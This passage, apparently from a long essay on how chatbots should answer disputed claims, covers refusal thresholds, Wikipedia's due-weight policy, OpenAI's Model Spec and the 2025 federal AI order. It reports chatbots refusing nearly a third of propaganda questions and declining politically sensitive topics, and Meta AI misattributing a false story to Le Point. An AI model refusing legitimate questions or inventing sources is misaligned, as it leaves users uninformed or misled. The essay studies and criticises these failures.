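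If all the other replies were correct, the share of correct ones rose by 14 percentage points, from 51% to 65%, while the share of false ones rose by 17. By the threshold rule, this was worthwhile only if a false answer does less than 0.82 (14/17) times as much harm as a correct one does good. For most questions about propaganda, the 2024 chatbots were probably better, even though they refused nearly a third of the time.

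But a user who gets a bare refusal learns nothing about the claim, and the refusal may have nothing to do with evidence. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favorable to China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Without an explanation, a user can't tell whether a chatbot refused because of censorship or because it lacked reliable sources.

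### When every source is a partisan

When a model has searched and found only partisan sources, it can report who makes the claim, that it found no independent check, and how likely claims of this kind are to be true. This is better than repeating the claim or refusing to answer.

Naming the source lets users apply what they already know about it. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. In contrast, Alyukov and colleagues found replies that linked to Pravda sites without supporting the false claim. About a third of these replies created a false balance by presenting the sites as part of a landscape of "conflicting reports".

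A partisan's word is usually weak evidence, because partisans would say much the same thing whether or not it was true. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5% of company-sponsored ones. If half the drugs deserved a favorable report, companies must have reported favorably on at least 90% of the undeserving drugs to reach their overall rate of 95%. A favorable company report could then multiply the odds that a drug is good by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, compared with at most about 4.2 for a favorable nonprofit report. The real difference may be smaller, because companies may choose to sponsor studies of more promising drugs. By the same reasoning, partisans are worth listening to when they admit something against their own interests, because they rarely do so unless it is true.

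The lack of an independent check is sometimes strong evidence against a claim. If a Danish pilot had died in Ukraine, Danish newspapers would almost certainly have reported it. Suppose the chance of finding an independent report is 95% if the story is true and 10% if it is false. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the story is true by 0.05/0.90, or about 1/18. But if a village healer says that a local plant relieves headaches, researchers probably wouldn't have tested it whether or not it works, so the lack of studies is almost no evidence against the claim. A model should consider what it would expect to find if the claim were true, and search properly before saying that it found nothing.

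Some kinds of claims are also more likely to be true than others. Nobody has counted how often supplement sellers or warring governments are right, so a model will usually have to give a rough estimate in words. It also has to choose how broad a category to use, because "health claims" and "health claims that only the seller makes" may be true at very different rates. The narrower category is usually the better guide if the model has any information about it.

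A good answer to the parent asking about Ulvexa would be: "I can't tell you it's safe. The only pages I found about it seem to come from people selling it, and I found no independent tests. Sellers often make claims like these without good evidence, so I wouldn't give it to a child without asking a doctor or pharmacist."

The warning comes first so that users see it before the false claims. NPR's test included a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than none, but doubted that they excuse an answer that makes users scroll through disinformation to reach them.

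#### New and neglected truths

A true claim can also begin with a few confident people and no independent support. In the early 1980s, most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Two doctors in Perth, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that bacteria cause ulcers. Much of the early case for the idea came from them, and they had an interest in being right. They won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering the bacterium and its role in ulcers.

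Suppose one in 20 medical claims of this kind turns out to be true. A flat "no" then has a credence of 0.95, and the threshold rule allows it only if a mistake does less than 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Wrongly dismissing a cure for a common disease could easily do more harm than that. In 1984, it would have served patients and researchers better to give the fuller answer that two doctors in Perth had evidence for a bacterial cause, that other laboratories had yet to confirm it, and that most such claims fail. A reader could then have decided whether the evidence was worth a closer look. If checking a claim takes 1 unit of effort and one claim in 20 is true, checking is worthwhile whenever a true claim would be worth more than 20 units.

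The same answer can therefore protect people from most false claims without hiding the occasional true one. It does spread false claims a little, and some users will remember the claim but forget the warning. When acting on a false claim could be dangerous, as with giving a child an untested supplement, the model should also firmly advise against acting on it yet.

The tests by NPR, Alyukov and colleagues, and Wack and colleagues can't show whether models strike this balance, because they included only false claims. A model that called every obscure claim false would have scored perfectly. A better test would also include true claims that had little coverage at the time, such as early reports of a drug's side effects that later studies confirmed. It would give the model only the pages that existed before the confirmation and score the credence it stated.

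## Written rules: Wikipedia, OpenAI's Model Spec and the US federal order on AI neutrality

Some organizations have written rules for treating disputed claims. Wikipedia's editors have relied on theirs for more than 20 years. OpenAI has published rules for its models since 2024, and in July 2025 the US government set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. All three sets of rules depend on reliable sources, but different people decide which sources are reliable.

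### Due weight on Wikipedia

Under Wikipedia's policy on due weight, an article should represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the public or with editors doesn't count. Editors sort views using a test that Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, proposed in 2003.

- If a majority holds a view, it should be easy to support from standard reference works.
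- If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent supporters.
- If only a tiny minority holds it, it doesn't belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about the view itself.

Editors also prefer textbooks and review articles, whose authors have already assessed the research as a whole, to individual papers. Two experts who write 50 papers each therefore gain little space for their view. To write that most scientists accept a claim, an editor needs a source that says so directly, and can't just count papers.

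The policy governs what editors report, and it excludes the view of a tiny minority "regardless of whether it is true". In 1984, an editor following it would have given the bacterial theory of ulcers a sentence at most, and would have expanded it only as reviews and textbooks changed. This suits an encyclopedia, because anonymous volunteers can check a claim against a textbook much more easily than they can judge a new theory. But someone who asks a model about a new treatment wants to know how likely it is to work. If four-fifths of the sources favor one view, that view gets roughly four-fifths of the space, but this share is not the probability that the view is true. Editors can't add their own estimate, because another policy bans original research.

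### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Unlike an encyclopedia, a model can't leave out an awkward topic, because the user has asked about it.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks the possible outcomes of answering a hard question. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This extends the threshold rule to hedged answers, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next. If the five outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3, and the model has credence p in its answer, a hedged answer has an expected score of 1.8p − 1 and a confident one 4p − 3. The model should then decline when p is below about 0.56, hedge when it is between 0.56 and 0.91, and answer without hedging above that. If a hedged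 right answer scored only 0.3 instead of 0.8, the model should never hedge.

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec had a chapter called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says models should be objective by default but willing to explore any topic from any perspective, and that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the line "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". On this view, abstaining from a controversial question isn't automatically neutral.

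The chapter's rule on objectivity resembled Wikipedia's policy, except that a model had to consider the evidence for a view as well as its prominence. It was to describe the significant views fairly, explain how much support each has and give them attention accordingly, without making poorly supported claims look more credible than they are. Under the rule on uncertainty, models were to qualify their answers when a question went beyond their knowledge, particularly when the uncertainty should affect what the user does.

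These two rules differed in authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has five levels of instruction. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, but a user can override a "user" rule by explicitly asking, and context alone can override a "guideline". Objectivity was a user-level rule and expressing uncertainty only a guideline, as Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* noted of the February version. A user who asked for one-word answers might therefore unintentionally override the uncertainty guideline. Truthfulness should still have prevented the worst results, because OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists it with objectivity among the defaults that only explicit instructions can override.

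OpenAI revised the Spec again on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification matters for fringe claims because users often build them into their questions, as when they ask *why* vaccines cause autism.

#### What survived October 2026

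On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the whole Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A Japanese comparison of the two versions, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), shows that the heading "Seek the truth together" is gone and that "Be honest and transparent" is one of the new headings.

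Objectivity is still the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. A user who sounds skeptical about vaccines has therefore not asked for a skeptical answer. Honesty, one of the five values, now includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, although a value is not itself a level of authority.

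In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He found no change to the levels of authority or the "red-line" principles, which include a promise never to use OpenAI's own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. "Seek the truth together" comes from a superseded version, but much of its substance remains.

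Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Disputed claims are often hard cases. A rule to be objective about the origin of COVID-19 doesn't specify whether a model should give the 77% estimate, the range of opinion or both.

The Spec is also a target that OpenAI's models don't fully meet. In March 2026 OpenAI published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and it believes the results show broad improvement over time. But OpenAI acknowledges that the tests use few prompts for such a broad document. They also predate the October version, so they are weak evidence of how today's models treat disputed claims.

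### The federal order

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

The federal order's first principle is truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second principle is ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This exception is close to OpenAI's rule that a model may take a side on request. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so its idea of neutrality is politically disputed.

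The White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain basic documents from the vendor, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. Users also need a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency may ask for more detail, for example about the vendor's tests for bias. The order itself lets vendors show compliance by disclosing their specifications, so a document like the Model Spec can serve as evidence.

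Agencies check documents, so they don't have to draw up a list of correct answers. But when a user complains about a particular answer, someone has to decide whether the information behind it was reliable, and the order doesn't define "reliable information". The vendor decides first, by training the model. The agency has the stronger position in a dispute, because it can judge that the model breaks the principles and, if the vendor doesn't fix it, end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

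This is awkward when the buyer has a stake in the answer. The Department of Health and Human Services buys AI systems and also oversees the CDC, whose website disputes the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism. A contract could reduce the problem by requiring that outside sources, such as the National Academies of Sciences, decide whether information is reliable.

### Two questions under three sets of rules

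The evidence has not settled the origin of COVID-19, while the claim that vaccines cause autism comes from a loud minority. The table shows the answers each set of rules would probably produce on these two topics.

| Rules | Where did COVID-19 come from? | Do vaccines cause autism? | Who judges the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's policy | Most space for a natural origin, less for a laboratory accident, no estimate by the editors | No. The contrary claim appears as a rejected view | Volunteer editors, in public discussion |
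| Model Spec | Both explanations, with the support for each and possibly an estimate | No, with reasons. The model may set out the opposing case on explicit request | OpenAI in training, and the model when it answers |
| Federal order | Uncertain, unless the agency relies on the White House page | No if the agency relies on the studies, "uncertain" if it relies on the CDC page | The vendor, then the agency |

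On the origin of COVID-19, the rules differ mainly in how they treat estimates. A Wikipedia editor can report that surveyed experts gave a natural origin a 77% chance on average, but can't combine the survey with later evidence to produce a new figure. A model following OpenAI's rules can combine them. The federal order only requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty, so "nobody knows" would satisfy it as well as a careful estimate would.

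The disagreement over vaccines is more serious because two official-looking sources now contradict each other. A cautious vendor might decide that the order calls for hedging, which would be wrong because the CDC only reinterpreted old studies. Wikipedia's editors can report that the CDC revised its page, since reliable sources covered the revision, while still stating that vaccines don't cause autism.

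Wikipedia's rules work less well as a model for obscure questions, because Wikipedia has no article on a topic if no reliable source has covered it. A parent who asks a chatbot about a supplement like Ulvexa still needs a reply, and "I found no independent tests" is more useful than no answer.

### Whether hedging keeps values out of advice

The federal order assumes that a model can give factual answers without making political judgments. Philosophers of science have long debated whether any adviser can. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas later developed this into the argument from inductive risk. The argument is another form of the threshold rule, since choosing L means deciding how much a mistake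 matters.

Gregor Betz replies that advisers can avoid the choice by hedging. They can state a range or a probability, or make their assumptions explicit, until what they assert is beyond reasonable doubt. An adviser who declares that COVID-19 came from an animal has implicitly chosen a value of L, but one who reports that experts gave this a 77% chance on average has not, because the report is true however harmful it would be to get the origin wrong. Elected officials can then apply their own values. Betz thinks democracy requires experts to supply facts and officials to choose goals.

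Critics doubt that advice can be both that certain and useful. Daniel Steel points out that even well-confirmed theories are less certain than truisms such as "coal burns", so advisers who said only things that certain would have little to offer. It is close to certain that COVID-19 came from either an animal or a research accident, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to tighten laboratory rules. Zeynep Pamuk argues that advice tends to become less useful as it becomes more neutral, partly because the added qualifications make it too complicated for nonexperts.

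Hedging also leaves some value judgments in place. Daniel Hicks notes that someone has to decide which doubts are reasonable. Rune Nyrup argues that values affect so many research choices that scientists can't see them all, let alone hedge for them. Even the 77% depends on whom the survey's organizers invited and how they worded the options.

Betz is right that stating a credence doesn't require choosing L, but as the critics point out, this doesn't make the credence neutral, and hedging has drawbacks too. A sensible test for a language model is whether a qualification could change what the user thinks or does. "Most of the evidence concerns MMR, and there is less on some other vaccines" could affect what a parent asks a doctor. "Science can never prove a negative" applies to almost every medical claim, so the parent learns nothing about vaccines from it, and it may make a well-tested claim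 sound doubtful.

### A speaker with millions of listeners

Some people think a popular model should be more reserved than an individual with the same evidence, because a bad answer from the model may reach millions of people rather than a few friends.

The number of listeners doesn't justify this by itself. Suppose a million people ask the same yes-or-no question. If each has a different adviser, and each adviser is independently right 80% of the time, about 200,000 people will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that is also right 80% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, there is an 80% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 20% chance that everybody does. The average number of people who get a wrong answer is again 200,000. More listeners multiply the expected benefits and harms equally, so the threshold for giving a flat answer stays the same.

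Average harm is higher when everyone relies on one model instead of independent advisers, if harm grows faster than the number of people misled. If a few parents wrongly refuse a vaccine, other people's immunity largely protects their children, but if most parents refuse it, the disease spreads. Suppose that harm is proportional to the square of the share of people misled, and that each adviser, like the model, has a 20% chance of being wrong. With independent advisers, about 20% of people are misled, so the harm is about 0.2² = 0.04. With one model, there is a 20% chance that everyone is misled, so the average harm is 0.2 × 1² = 0.2, five times as much. A shared mistake is also harder to notice, because nobody's neighbor has received a different answer.

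#### Do chatbots narrow what people read?

Scale might also reduce the variety of claims that people encounter. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (September 2026) reported that chatbot answers were nearly 19% less diverse than web search results. The primary study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), tested 27 models on 155 topics.

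Wright and colleagues put 200 prompts about each topic to every model, such as requests for an essay. A language model split the replies into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then measured diversity with a formula that ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. If four groups are equally common, D is 4. If one group has 70% of the claims and the other three have 10% each, D falls to about 2.6, because the rarer claims seldom appear.

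The most diverse chatbot scored 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. ScholarPeer reverses the percentage comparison. The search score is 18.7% higher than the chatbot's, so the chatbot's is 15.7% lower. The real gap is probably larger, because Wright and colleagues had a less complete sample of the search results and treat the search score as a minimum.

The study also found that the diversity of models' claims had increased substantially over three years, and that giving models web pages could increase it further. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. On topics tied to particular countries, what models had learned in training reflected English sources more than local ones, so a model may describe a dispute within a country differently from how people who live there see it.

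This is good evidence that chatbots repeat a narrower set of claims than the web contains, but weaker evidence that they leave people less informed. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a page of conspiracy theories could raise the score for web search. Few people read 40 pages on a topic, and someone who reads only the first result may see fewer claims than someone who reads a chatbot's summary. The prompts were also for general writing about a topic, not verdicts on disputed questions. A fair test of how models handle disputed questions would check whether their answers include the significant views and how much support each has.

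The findings don't support silence either, because a model that declines to discuss a topic contributes no claims, and more refusals could further narrow what users see. Models that draw on varied sources and report minority views would do more to address the problem.

#### The cost of withholding an estimate

A model's decision to abstain affects as many people as an answer would. Suppose researchers have good reason to put the chance that a common sweetener is harmful at 10%. Avoiding it causes each person 1 unit of inconvenience and prevents 4 units of harm if the sweetener is harmful. At 10%, avoiding it prevents 0.4 units of harm on average, which leaves each person 0.6 units worse off. If a model says only that the question is open, users may think the chances are even. They would then expect avoidance to prevent 2 units of harm and would reasonably avoid the sweetener. If a million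 people did this, they would be 600,000 units worse off in total because the model left out the estimate.

The estimate could also be wrong. If the sweetener really has a 50% chance of being harmful, everyone who hears "10%" and keeps using it is 1 unit worse off than if they had avoided it. Let *q* be the probability that the 10% figure is sound. Compared with silence, stating it gains 0.6 units with probability *q* and loses 1 unit with probability 1 − *q*, so it is worthwhile when

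0.6*q* > 1 − *q*,

or when *q* is above about 0.63. This threshold is the same for one listener as for a million. A larger audience does make it more worthwhile to find out whether the estimate is sound. An individual can't spend a month testing the calibration of a remark to a friend, but a company whose model will repeat an estimate to a million people can afford to.

A large audience is a better reason for a model to withhold its verdict when that verdict would add little to what users can already learn. On free will, the survey figures and the best arguments on each side already give users most of what they need, and millions of identical verdicts would reduce the variety of opinion. With the sweetener, people have to decide what to eat, and they are left to guess if the model withholds a sound estimate.
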